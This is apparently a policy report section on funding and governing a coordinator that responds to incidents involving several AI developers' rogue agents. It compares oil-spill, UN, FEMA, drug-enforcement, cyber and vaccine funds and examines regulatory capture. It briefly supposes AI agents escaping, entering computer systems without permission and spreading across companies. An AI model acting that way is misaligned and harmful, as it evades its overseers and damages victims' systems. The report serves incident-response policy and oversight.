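We found no proposal to give an AI incident coordinator discretionary money, although a more thorough search of the academic literature might find one. Mengesha comes closest, identifying free-riding and holdouts as obstacles to preparing for a crisis, but most of his rewards depend on plans that companies file in advance. He does not propose money that an official could spend during the crisis.

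American politicians have concentrated on rules, orders and penalties. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described proposals for audits, powers to suspend development and guidelines for controlling agents, but no fund for responders. A Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September dealt mainly with liability and disclosure, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, argued that companies whose AI products cause harm should have to pay for it, as other manufacturers do.

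Hawley's view may help explain why nobody seems to have proposed a fund. It would be hard to justify using public money to persuade a company with billions of dollars in revenue to fix a problem it caused. But that objection applies only to the responsible party. A maintainer, host or rival developer that did nothing to cause the incident has a fair claim to reimbursement, and the coordinator could pay it immediately and try to recover the money from the responsible party later.

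## What happened where coordinators already had money to spend?

When oil spills into American waters, the government can pay for the clean-up and later recover the money from the responsible party. Of six existing arrangements, this is the closest to a fund for inducing cooperation in AI incidents. The other five pay for humanitarian aid, disaster relief, drug investigations, recovery from cyber-attacks and vaccines.

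A payment helps bring an organisation into a response only if it changes that organisation's decision. Reimbursing an agency that would have come anyway may be fair, but it adds nothing to the response. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to know what similar organisations did without the money. Evaluations of these arrangements rarely include such a comparison group, so the evidence of the money's effect is mostly circumstantial.

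### The oil-spill coordinator

A *federal on-scene coordinator* runs the response to each oil spill. The Coast Guard supplies the coordinator on the coast, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does so inland. The coordinator can have federal teams clean up the oil, or can monitor or direct the spiller's work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills*. The coordinator also decides how much cleaning is enough.

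The money comes from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports that the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year, up from $485 million in 2006. Most of that growth came from a tax on oil, lately nine cents a barrel, which was due to expire at the end of 2025. The fund could probably last for some time without the tax, because interest alone brought in $362 million in 2024, more than the government had recently been drawing from the fund each year.

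Coordinators cannot spend the whole balance as they like. The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title lets the president release up to $50 million a year for emergency work without a new vote in Congress. If that runs out, the Coast Guard can take repeated advances of up to $100 million each, but must notify Congress within 30 days of each one. The *Internal Revenue Code* title separately caps spending on any single incident at $1.5 billion.

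The Coast Guard has been able to take repeated advances only since December 2022. Before that it could take just one, so when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, Congress had to pass an exception to let it take more, which became law eight weeks after the explosion. An AI fund with a fixed ceiling could also need new legislation in the middle of an incident, and AI agents can do a lot of damage during a delay that long.

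Releasing money for an oil spill is simple. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *About Spill Response Funding*, its National Pollution Funds Center checks that oil has reached, or substantially threatens to reach, navigable waters or the shore, and gives coordinators access to the fund at any hour. Nobody has to decide that the spill is a national emergency. An AI fund could work similarly if its first payments depended on a fact that an official can check quickly, such as whether an AI agent has entered a computer system without permission.

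The fund pays federal agencies directly, and it reimburses states, local governments and tribes that have signed agreements with the coordinator. Anyone else with clean-up costs or losses can claim from the fund, but must usually ask the responsible party first and give it 90 days to settle. This process would be too slow for software maintainers and other small organisations, so an AI coordinator would need to be able to pay them directly.

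The spiller normally gets nothing from the fund. Under the U.S. Code, it can claim only if it has a legal defence or has already spent more than its liability limit. The law induces the spiller to cooperate mainly by making refusal expensive. A company that refuses to give reasonable help to the responsible official loses the benefit of its liability limit. If it disobeys a clean-up order without good cause, it can owe up to three times what its disobedience cost the fund.

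Losing a liability cap is a better penalty for a rich company than a fixed daily fine, because the penalty grows with the damage. In the participation condition, it raises *f*, the penalty for refusing, when the coordinator most needs the company's help. It would be harder to apply to AI, because the United States has no general cap on AI developers' liability that a coordinator could threaten to remove. A law could still make developers that refuse an order pay a multiple of the resulting response costs.

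The fund's administrators also typically don't bill the spiller for discovering the spill or making the initial assessment. An AI coordinator should copy this rule, because a developer unsure whether its agents have escaped would then have less reason to delay calling.

The fund may hardly matter when the responsible party is rich, but it matters much more when that party cannot pay. BP and the other companies responsible for Deepwater Horizon paid about $67 billion (in 2018 dollars) directly, so the fund's limit per incident was never at issue. BP's central role in the response also gave the company influence over that response.

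On 22 August 2025, a fire at Smitty's Supply, a lubricants company in Roseland, Louisiana, released millions of gallons of oil and chemicals. The company soon withdrew from the response because it lacked the money, and the EPA took over on 24 August. When it announced the later settlement, the EPA said that it and the state had agreed that the EPA was best placed to lead, partly because it had access to federal clean-up funds (EPA, 2025). The coordinator's access to money therefore helped determine who was in charge as well as who took part.

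Under a legal agreement in October, the company took responsibility for cleaning up its site and agreed to pay some of the government's costs. The EPA kept the right to take over again if the company failed, and arranged for the fund to reimburse Louisiana for continuing to clean the river and ponds. The White House budget office approved a $75 million advance for the clean-up in the 2026 financial year, according to OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*. One company's accident could have used up three-quarters of a $100 million fund.

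People disagree about the results. A year after the fire, the company's public relations firm said the company had completed every task the EPA required, but the mayor of Roseland called the clean-up slow and incomplete (Muller, 2026, *Damage, questions linger a year after Smitty's Supply disaster*). The mayor wanted an independent inspection of the work. The president of the surrounding parish said the company had cooperated, but by then it also faced a lawsuit from the state and federal governments, so its cooperation is weak evidence that money had an effect.

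The fund almost certainly changed what the EPA could do in August, since someone had to pay the contractors once the company had left. Its effect on Louisiana is less clear, because the state had its own reasons to clean the river and might have done some of the work without reimbursement, though probably less of it, or done it later. No evaluation appears to have compared how states respond with and without the fund.

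### UN pooled funds

UN humanitarian coordinators have much less authority. Each leads the response in one country, but the agencies and charities working there answer to their own headquarters, boards and donors. A coordinator can ask the World Food Programme to change its plans but cannot order it to. An AI coordinator with only convening authority would be in a similar position.

In some countries, the coordinator also controls a *country-based pooled fund*. Donors pay into it without tying their money to particular projects, and the coordinator decides what to support, with advice from a board of donors, UN agencies and charities. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) manages the funds under its *Country-based Pooled Funds Global Guidelines* (2022). In recent years, donors have given the funds a total of roughly $1 billion a year, a small part of all humanitarian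 spending.

UN agencies, international and local charities, and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations can receive grants, and no declaration is necessary. In an ordinary round, the coordinator announces priorities, organisations submit proposals and committees review them. The coordinator can also use a reserve for sudden emergencies, which has a shorter process.

This gives organisations a reason to join in planning, because proposals that fit the shared priorities are more likely to succeed. Supporters say the funds strengthen coordinators in this way. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the funds. K4D's *Country-based Pooled Funds for Humanitarian Financing*, a review of the research, relied mostly on reports by organisations that ran or took part in the funds and found only limited comparative analysis.

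The main evaluation covered 18 funds between 2015 and 2018. OCHA commissioned it with six of the funds' donors (UN Evaluation Group, *Joint Humanitarian evaluation of the Evaluation Pooled Fund*, 2019). The evaluators visited countries including Somalia, South Sudan and Afghanistan, interviewed people and reviewed documents (OCHA, 2019). They judged the funds against OCHA's own policy. Through these methods, evaluators can find problems and learn how participants think the money affected them, but they could not determine how well organisations would have cooperated without a fund because they had no comparison group of similar countries.

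The effect of funding on decisions probably depends on the recipient. A local charity with no other donor may be unable to run a project without a grant, so the grant determines whether it takes part. A large UN agency with its own donors might have done the same work anyway, and may go to coordination meetings mainly to protect its share of the money. Its attendance could still be useful if it shares information there, but an agency that attends to win grants may be less helpful when none are available.

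An AI coordinator could use money in the same way, by announcing what a response lacks and paying organisations that offer to provide it. This would work best with hosts, maintainers and evaluators that need the income. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can refuse the money more easily than even the largest UN agency, because it doesn't depend on donors.

The proposal process would also have to be much shorter. The current process might suit preparation, such as paying for drills or a forensics team on standby, but agents could move through several companies' systems while a committee was reading applications. Faster decisions would leave less time to check why a particular organisation got the money. This is already a weakness of the UN funds. In OIOS's *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025), the UN's internal auditors found oversight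 effective overall but wanted more transparency in the selection of partners.

### FEMA's mission assignments

FEMA can instruct other federal agencies and pay them for the work. It does this through a *mission assignment*, a work order that directs an agency to complete a specific task and identifies the funds for it (FEMA, 2018). For example, FEMA might have the Army Corps of Engineers install generators at a hospital. It can issue these orders after the president declares a major disaster or emergency, or shortly before an expected declaration.

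FEMA pays for mission assignments with part of the Disaster Relief Fund, to which Congress has recently added around $20 billion or more a year. The assigned agency does the work, certifies that its costs are reasonable and relevant to the task, and bills FEMA, according to FEMA's *Federal Agency Mission Assignments*.

Federal law allows the president to direct agencies to help in a disaster with or without reimbursement, so the payment is not strictly necessary. But an agency that had to use its own budget would have a reason to send fewer people or to argue that the task belonged to someone else. Reimbursement removes much of this reason, so it probably affects how much an agency helps more than whether it helps at all.

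FEMA's rules also discourage it from paying for work that would happen anyway. Agencies that provide disaster help under their own legal powers must use their own money and can seek reimbursement only for mission assignments, according to *Federal Agencies Providing Disaster Assistance*. An AI coordinator could adopt a similar rule, for example by paying a rival developer to help a victim's forensic team but refusing to pay the responsible party for repairing its own model.

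COVID-19 was the largest recent test of mission assignments. By 9 March 2022, FEMA had approved 1,756 of them and committed more than $8.3 billion, an average of about $4.7 million each, according to HSToday. *FEMA’s Management of Mission Assignments to Other Federal Agencies Needs Improvement* (DHS OIG, 2022) concluded that FEMA had processed the money on time but had not overseen its use well enough. For instance, FEMA had not made detailed cost estimates at the start or properly checked costs before closing assignments.

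The inspector general recommended that FEMA get documents to support more than $103 million of spending and review whether the costs followed the rules. The missing documents suggest that a coordinator will find it hard to both pay quickly and check carefully during an emergency, though they do not prove that agencies wasted the money. An AI coordinator could pay part of the expected cost immediately and the rest once an organisation had documented its work.

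The audit was about money and did not measure whether reimbursement made agencies more cooperative. It also did not compare reimbursed agencies with agencies that FEMA had directed to do similar work without reimbursement. Even from a favourable result, we could infer little about private developers, because the president can overrule federal agencies, whereas an AI company can refuse a request and hire lawyers.

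### Grants for drug investigations

The High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas programme uses grants to build cooperation before any particular case arises. Congress created it in 1988 to help federal, state, local and tribal police forces share intelligence and work together, according to *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) Program*. The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy controls the grants, which agencies in the areas it designates can use for joint investigations.

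The programme grew from five areas and $25 million in 1990 to 20 areas and about $162 million in 1998, according to *Information on High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program*. By 2024, it had 33 areas and just under $300 million. The money comes from the annual budget, so agencies do not have to wait for a declaration.

Each area receives a base amount that depends partly on its size and its previous funding. The area directors and the drug-policy office jointly set national priorities for distributing the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) Program* (2025). The base amount lets an area keep experienced staff, and keeping such staff would also be useful for AI incidents. But an area gains little by cooperating better if it expects the same amount anyway.

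Congress once made this problem worse. From the 1998 financial year, it required the office to give every existing area at least as much money as the year before, according to *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The office could reward an area with more money but could not cut its funding for cooperating poorly. An AI coordinator that paid companies annual retainers would need to be able to stop paying those that failed to help.

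A smaller discretionary fund provides better evidence. Starting in 2002, the drug-policy office offered some areas extra money to investigate the international trafficking organisations on a government priority list. The Senate Appropriations Committee worried that this would draw the areas away from their regional work and asked GAO to examine it.

GAO's *Drug Control* found that 17 of the 28 areas had received extra money between 2002 and 2004, and that the investigations it funded were consistent enough with the programme's mission. Officials in some of the other areas said that the guidance was unclear, that they had too little information about how to apply, or that their local cases had no link to the listed organisations. The drug-policy office replied that areas should concentrate on local activities with effects elsewhere.

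A discretionary fund cannot change an organisation's decision if the organisation doesn't know how to get the money. The coordinator for AI incidents should therefore publish a short application and send it to likely recipients in advance. This would help small organisations most, because they don't have staff looking for government grants.

It is much harder to say whether the extra money produced new cooperation. Some areas may have started investigations because of it, while others may have used it for investigations already under way. The 11 areas that received nothing are a poor comparison group because some had no relevant cases, so comparing arrests in the two groups would partly measure where the traffickers operated.

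### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is the only one of the six arrangements meant for cyber-attacks, so it is the most likely to pay for the response to an attack by AI agents. Congress created it in November 2021. CISA can use it to support governments and private organisations after a significant cyber incident. According to the *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024), the fund was to receive $100 million in instalments of $20 million a year.

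OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* shows that CISA can spend $19.95 million of the fund's $20 million a year. The remaining quarter of one per cent goes to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

Money for a response becomes available only after the Secretary of Homeland Security declares a significant incident. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary must first consult the National Cyber Director and find that such an incident has occurred or is imminent and that ordinary resources are probably insufficient. CISA can then coordinate the response and provide technical help, grants and other support. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title makes private organisations eligible, as well as federal, state, local and tribal bodies.

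According to PolicyRisk's *Domestic Security*, the law requires recipients to report how they used the money, which must add to other government funding for the incident, not replace it. The requirement to add to other funding is sensible, but it does not ensure that the money changes anyone's decision. A hospital might use a grant to replace servers it would otherwise have replaced from its own savings.

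The department appears never to have made a declaration, and there is no public record of one after the July attack on Hugging Face, so the fund has probably never paid for a response. There is therefore no evidence on whether the fund's money makes organisations cooperate, and there cannot be any until CISA spends it.

The high threshold may partly explain this. An official may hesitate to call an incident nationally significant, especially if the main victim is one company that has already contained the damage. The budget office also barred the department from using the 2023 instalment until five working days after the department had submitted a final plan for running the fund, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022). Requiring a plan was reasonable for a new programme, but the department needed to finish it before an emergency.

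The oil fund has a much lower threshold, and coordinators use it routinely. An AI fund could combine the two approaches by letting the coordinator make small payments after a simple factual check and requiring a declaration only for large ones. The coordinator could then pay a maintainer $5,000 for a weekend's work without waiting for a cabinet secretary to decide whether the incident threatened national security.

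Like Presidential Policy Directive 41, CISA's fund might also not cover a multi-developer incident without a break-in.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed is the only one of the six cases in which a coordinator paid several wealthy, competing developers. The US government launched it in May 2020 to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The health and defence departments controlled the money. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, led the scientific side, and his ties to the industry drew criticism.

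Officials started with about 100 possible vaccines and cut the list to 14, then to eight, according to the broadcaster WGCU (2021). GAO's *The Funding* reports that by the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to six companies: AstraZeneca, Janssen, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. The government released the money through contracts with each company. For some companies, it supported both clinical development and manufacturing, while for others it announced support only for making or buying doses.

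GAO reported that by 30 January 2021, five of the six vaccines had reached the last phase of clinical trials and regulators had authorised two, from Pfizer and Moderna. Early results put the effectiveness of both at around 95%. The two companies had very different arrangements, so comparing them can show a little about what the money changed.

According to WGCU, Pfizer wanted an assured market if its vaccine worked, rather than money upfront. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists its contract as 100 million doses for $1.9 billion. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020, a week before Moderna's. US government development money therefore cannot explain Pfizer's success, although its German partner, BioNTech, had public funding from Germany. The advance order may still have encouraged Pfizer to make more doses, or to reserve more of them for Americans.

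The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* lists Moderna among the companies that received federal support for vaccine development. Moderna received $483 million in April 2020 and another $472 million later, as well as orders for doses. It had never brought a product to market, and its 2019 revenue was about $60 million, compared with roughly $52 billion at Pfizer. Moderna would almost certainly have tried to develop a vaccine without Operation Warp Speed, but it would have struggled to run a large trial and expand manufacturing at the same time.

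The money most plausibly changed decisions about manufacturing. A company normally waits for trial results before making a new vaccine in large quantities, because it would have to throw away the doses if the vaccine failed. The government took on much of this risk, so companies could start earlier. A coordinator for AI incidents could similarly pay a small company to build a repair tool before anyone knew whether it would work.

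These comparisons are only suggestive. Two companies are too few to compare reliably, and Pfizer and Moderna differed in wealth, experience and partners as well as in how the government paid them. Urgency, earlier research on the same technology and the size of the potential market also gave companies strong reasons to move quickly. No country ran the same vaccine effort at the same time without government money.

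We can learn less from the programme about cooperation between rivals. The government mostly dealt with each company separately, and one good vaccine would have justified the programme. The six companies were also substitutes for one another, so none could hold out for most of the budget. By contrast, the response to a multi-developer AI incident may fail unless every developer stops its own agents.

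Moderna, AstraZeneca, Janssen and Novavax worked with the National Institutes of Health on trials with similar designs, and a shared board monitored safety. Pfizer ran its own trial with a separate board. This fits the idea that companies accept more coordination when they accept public money, but the companies with the least capacity may have wanted both the money and the help.

Officials could have asked the companies what made the difference. GAO found in *HHS-DOD CAG Partnership* that the programme's successor had started a lessons-learned review without planning to collect information from stakeholders. GAO itself gathered some views from company representatives, but a supplier hoping for another contract has little reason to say that the first one was unnecessary. An AI coordinator could get better evidence by recording what each organisation has already agreed to do before offering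 any money.

### How similar are these cases to an AI incident?

The oil-spill coordinator is the best legal model because it can give orders, get money quickly and make the responsible party pay. The UN coordinator is a better model for dealing with organisations that cannot be ordered to act. Operation Warp Speed dealt with the companies most similar to AI developers, but it had months to negotiate with them.

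The biggest difference between these cases and AI incidents is how easily the coordinator can check the work. An inspector can look for oil on a river, and a government that orders vaccines can count the doses. An AI coordinator would find it much harder to tell whether a developer has found every copy of an escaped agent or searched all its logs, so it could pay for work without knowing whether it was done well.

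The table compares each case with a multi-developer AI incident. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements.

| Case | How quickly must money or help arrive? | How many organisations? | How wealthy are they? | Can the coordinator see what they do? | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-developer AI incident** | Within hours or days | Two or more developers, plus hosts, victims and agencies | Large developers are very rich; many others are not | Poorly, without access to logs and technical staff | – |
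| Oil spills | Within hours | Usually one spiller, with several agencies and contractors | Ranges from oil giants to companies that cannot pay | Mostly, through inspections and sampling | Fairly close |
| UN pooled funds | Days to months | Often dozens in one country | Most depend on donors | Partly, through reports and visits where access is safe | Close on authority, weak on wealth and speed |
| FEMA mission assignments | Within hours or days | Potentially dozens of federal agencies | All have public budgets | Partly, through reports and bills | Close on speed, weak on independence |
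| Drug-trafficking-area grants | Over a yearly budget cycle | Many agencies in each area | All have public budgets | Partly, through joint work and performance reports | Weak, except for preparation |
| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Within hours or days, but apparently untested | Potentially many companies and public bodies | Mixed | Partly, depending on what victims share | Close in design, with no known results |
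| Operation Warp Speed | Within weeks or months | Six main companies | Ranges from a small biotech company to very rich ones | Mostly, through trial results and deliveries | Close on competition and wealth, weak on speed |

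## How could the coordinator or the fund be captured?

An AI coordinator that cannot easily check a developer's work has to take much of it on trust. If it defers to the developer, it may have been captured, or it may have no better source of information. An industry getting what it wants is therefore not enough to show capture, though people often assume it is.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that critics diagnose capture too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' point of view. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture, but it contains only one interested person's prediction.

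Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To show that it has happened, a critic needs:

- a statement of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
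- evidence that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A law creating the coordinator could make the public interest easier to state. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests identifying the public interest from the purposes of statutes Congress has passed. If the law said the fund existed to contain incidents and protect victims, paying a rich developer for repairs it had already promised while a hospital waited for help would be evidence of a shift away from that purpose.

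Intent is much harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake. Their standard suits accusing an official of being captured, but it is too strict for choosing safeguards. A coordinator should be able to exclude an adviser who owns shares in a developer from decisions about that developer, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

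Capture also comes in degrees. Under *weak capture*, special interests reduce a policy's benefit, but the public is still better off than without it. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off abolishing the policy or replacing it completely. If the developers in the earlier example had deliberately misled the coordinator into paying them 75 when 29 would have been enough, the public would still have benefited, because containing the incident was worth 200. A coordinator that helped a developer pretend its agents were under control could be worse than no coordinator, because victims would stop looking for those agents.

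Developers, forensics firms and politicians could each try to capture the coordinator, for different reasons. A developer would usually want it to declare few incidents, give lenient orders and keep embarrassing evidence private. A forensics firm that depended on the fund for income would want more declarations and larger retainers. A politician might want the coordinator to reward an ally, punish a critic or delay bad news until after an election.

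People disagree about how vulnerable AI policy is to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk is unusually high because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials get their expertise from those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It also expects many other groups to pressure an AI regulator, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Both arguments are mostly about regulation in general. Relying on developers' expertise seems more worrying in an emergency, because officials have less time to find a second opinion.

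### BP and the size of the oil spill

When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the US government had very few people who understood deepwater wells. Draft staff papers from the national commission on the spill, based partly on confidential interviews, describe how much the government depended on BP.

The industry's regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most four or five employees overseeing BP's work in Houston, according to the commission's *Stopping the Spill*. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Another thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

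BP wrote the procedures for each attempt to close the well, and officials approved them. The regulator checked whether a procedure was safe and followed the rules, but did not suggest alternatives or judge whether it was likely to work. BP also controlled the underwater robots and the ships above the well. In some parts of the response, Coast Guard members reported to BP employees, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*.

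This did not matter much for stopping the leak, which both BP and the public wanted. But they had opposite interests in measuring it, because the law set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 if BP had been grossly negligent. At the lower rate, an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day instead of 60,000 could save BP $55 million a day.

The commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* traces how the estimates changed. The table's figures are in barrels of oil a day and are based on the assumption at the time that oil made up about half of the flow from the pipe.

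| Date (2010) | Who made the estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Apparently BP, without supporting documents | Up to 1,000 |
| 26 April | A government scientist | About 5,000 |
| 27 April | John Amos, of the website SkyTruth | 5,000–20,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer | 26,500 |
| 13 May | Three scientists using BP's first public video | 10,000–50,000 |
| 19 May | One of the three, after BP released video of a second leak | About 50,000 |

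Raloff, in *Poor initial Gulf spill numbers did 'not impact' response*, puts the real rate closer to 60,000, but the government kept 5,000 as its official figure until 27 May.

BP later pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, including obstruction of Congress, and a court ordered it to pay $4 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. The department says the company admitted that a senior executive had manipulated internal estimates to understate the flow and withheld data that contradicted the 5,000 figure. BP said the obstruction count concerned two communications to a member of Congress. The executive denied wrongdoing. A judge dismissed the obstruction charge against him in 2015, and a jury acquitted him of lying to investigators.

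Separately, the US financial regulator alleged that BP told investors the flow was 5,000 barrels of oil a day when its internal data suggested it could be as high as 146,000 (SEC, 2012). BP paid $525 million to settle that case.

BP's admissions are strong evidence of intent, but they do not show that BP caused all of the government's error. The 5,000 figure came from a government scientist, who sent it in a one-page email to warn that 1,000 was far too low. He called it a very rough estimate, but other officials treated it as settled for a month. Better methods existed, as the outside scientists showed within a day of seeing the first video.

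The effect on the clean-up is also uncertain. Thad Allen, who led the national response, told the commission that the low figures made no difference because responders always assumed the worst. The commission's staff thought a better estimate might have led the government to appoint Allen sooner and move equipment faster. This looks like weak capture, limited to one important number and made worse by the government's own mistakes.

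BP also ran what amounted to its own inducement fund, whose money did not go through the coordinator. On 5 May, it gave $25 million each to Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana for their response plans. Two weeks later, it gave them another $70 million in total to promote tourism. Some states and parishes used BP's money to buy floating barriers, which left fewer for the coordinator to send where they would do the most good. The payments also gave local officials reason to think that BP was in charge.

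A rich AI developer could do the same by offering victims cash or free computing credits. Most victims would be glad of the help, and the coordinator shouldn't prevent it. But the coordinator should ban any condition that stops a victim from sharing evidence, and require the responsible party to disclose such payments.

### Independent technical staff

The government became much less dependent on BP over the following weeks. The energy secretary, Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, went to Houston with scientists from the national laboratories. At first they could only advise. By about June, BP was asking them to approve its plans before it sent the plans to Allen. The government also consulted experts from other oil companies.

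An AI coordinator needs engineers who can challenge a leading developer before an incident begins, because agents could do most of their damage in the first weeks. If 20 such engineers cost $1 million each a year, the coordinator would spend $20 million annually, even in years without an incident. Borrowing engineers from rival developers would be cheaper, but the rivals might exaggerate a competitor's failure or learn its secrets.

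Sharing raw evidence with outside researchers could let a smaller staff do more. BP's 30-second video did more to correct the official estimate of the leak than weeks of discussion inside the government. Server logs are more sensitive than that video because they can contain passwords and customers' data. Someone would have to remove these before the logs are shared, and that person should not work for the responsible party.

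Developers can fairly reply that a coordinator has to work closely with them because they know their own systems best. The commission's staff accepted the same point about oil companies, and close cooperation alone is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A coordinator could let a developer lead the work of stopping its agents, since both want the agents stopped. But someone other than the developer should count how many systems the agents entered, because that count could determine how much the developer has to pay.

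### The adviser with shares in GSK

Operation Warp Speed needed a leader who understood the vaccine industry. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser, had run the vaccines department at GlaxoSmithKline and sat on Moderna's board. His contract showed a financial interest in both companies, according to WNYC's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges*.

A federal employee would have had to sell such holdings or withdraw from decisions that affected them. Slaoui worked for the government through a contractor, reportedly for $1, so these rules did not apply to him (Office of Senator Warren, 2020). Other executives joined the programme in the same way, according to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID*.

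The health department said Slaoui had left Moderna's board, sold his shares in the company, and promised to donate to cancer research any value they had gained since just before his appointment. But he kept his GSK shares, which he described as his retirement. FDAnews' *Coronavirus Subcommittee Seeks Answers on Warp Speed Conflicts of Interests* gives their reported value as $10 million. GSK and its partner Sanofi obtained a $2.1 billion deal to supply 100 million doses.

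Campaigners complained to the health department's inspector general, whose ruling allowed Slaoui to keep his investments (Common Dreams, 2020). They later filed two more complaints, according to Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest*. Slaoui maintained that he only gave advice and made no decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office found this implausible because he was one of the programme's two leaders.

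Slaoui had a real conflict of interest, but no official inquiry appears to have found that he steered money to GSK. Sanofi and GSK were among the world's largest vaccine makers, so the government might well have chosen them anyway. Capture is therefore far from proven, but the arrangement was still a mistake because it left the public unable to tell whether the companies had won the contract on merit.

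A coordinator could avoid this by applying the same rules of disclosure and recusal to everyone who advises it, whether employees, contractors or volunteers. *Recusal* means taking no part in a decision that affects one's own interests. The main drawback is losing expertise. Many of the people who best understand advanced models own shares in the companies that make them, and can find those shares hard to sell quickly if the company is private. In an incident involving four developers, an adviser with shares in one of them might have to withdraw from most of the response.

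A reasonable compromise would let an adviser who owns shares in a developer explain how a system works but not help choose orders or payments. The adviser would have to tell the others in the meeting about the shares. Slaoui claimed that he only advised, which shows how easily this exception could become a loophole, so the adviser must not also run the programme. The coordinator should also appoint advisers with different employers and backgrounds.

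### A stockpile with one main supplier

Long before COVID-19, Emergent BioSolutions was an important government supplier, making the only anthrax vaccine licensed in the United States. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade the government had spent nearly half of the national medical stockpile's budget on the company's anthrax vaccines. The government had little bargaining power because it could not buy the vaccine elsewhere.

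The government had also helped pay for Emergent's Baltimore factory so that it would be ready for a pandemic. In May 2020, the company received a $628 million contract to support COVID-19 vaccine production, according to Good Morning America. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca hired it to make the active ingredient in their vaccines. Emergent then contaminated millions of doses, and by May 2021 the United States had not used any COVID-19 vaccine made by Emergent (Roll Call's *Executives defend quality control at troubled COVID-19 vaccine plant*, 2021).

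The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Committees’ Report on Emergent BioSolutions Uncovers Extensive Vaccine Manufacturing Failures* (2022) reports that officials awarded the contract despite warnings about Emergent's readiness, and accuses the company of deliberately hiding problems. Emergent replied that it had repeatedly invited regulators to inspect the factory. By August 2022, 525 million doses had been wasted, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

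The investigators worked for Democratic committee chairs and were examining a Republican administration's contract, which is a reason for caution about the motives they describe, but the manufacturing failures are much better established. The subcommittee also said in April 2021 that it was investigating whether Emergent had unduly influenced what the stockpile bought (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2021). That remains an allegation, since the committees' later reports on the company focused mainly on the COVID-19 contract and the factory.

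Officials may have chosen Emergent without any improper pressure, because few other factories were available. Even so, a government can come to depend on one supplier through a series of sensible decisions. Each payment to Emergent for staying ready made the company more useful and made it harder for a competitor to catch up.

An AI coordinator could make the same mistake by always keeping one forensics firm on retainer. That firm would learn how the coordinator worked and build tools for its systems. After a few years, no other firm could easily replace it, and the coordinator might have to accept higher prices or poor work.

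The obvious safeguard is to retain at least two firms and give each real work. If a retainer cost $2 million a year, a second firm would double the bill. More people would also have access to sensitive logs, and each firm would get less practice. A second firm still seems worthwhile for forensics and evaluation, where several firms can do the work. It would help little when the coordinator needs an official patch that only one developer can supply.

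### Shared outlook and career moves

Officials can favour an industry without being paid or threatened, because they have come to see problems as its employees do. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how this and other forms of influence might affect American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals.

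Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of the information that reaches officials. Seven thought officials might defer to people in the industry because of their status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

These counts show which routes worried the experts, not how often each route changed a policy. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the incidents of 2026 and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force. The interviews are still a useful warning for a coordinator, because a developer that controlled the logs and supplied the experts who interpreted them could influence both the coordinator's agenda and the information it received.

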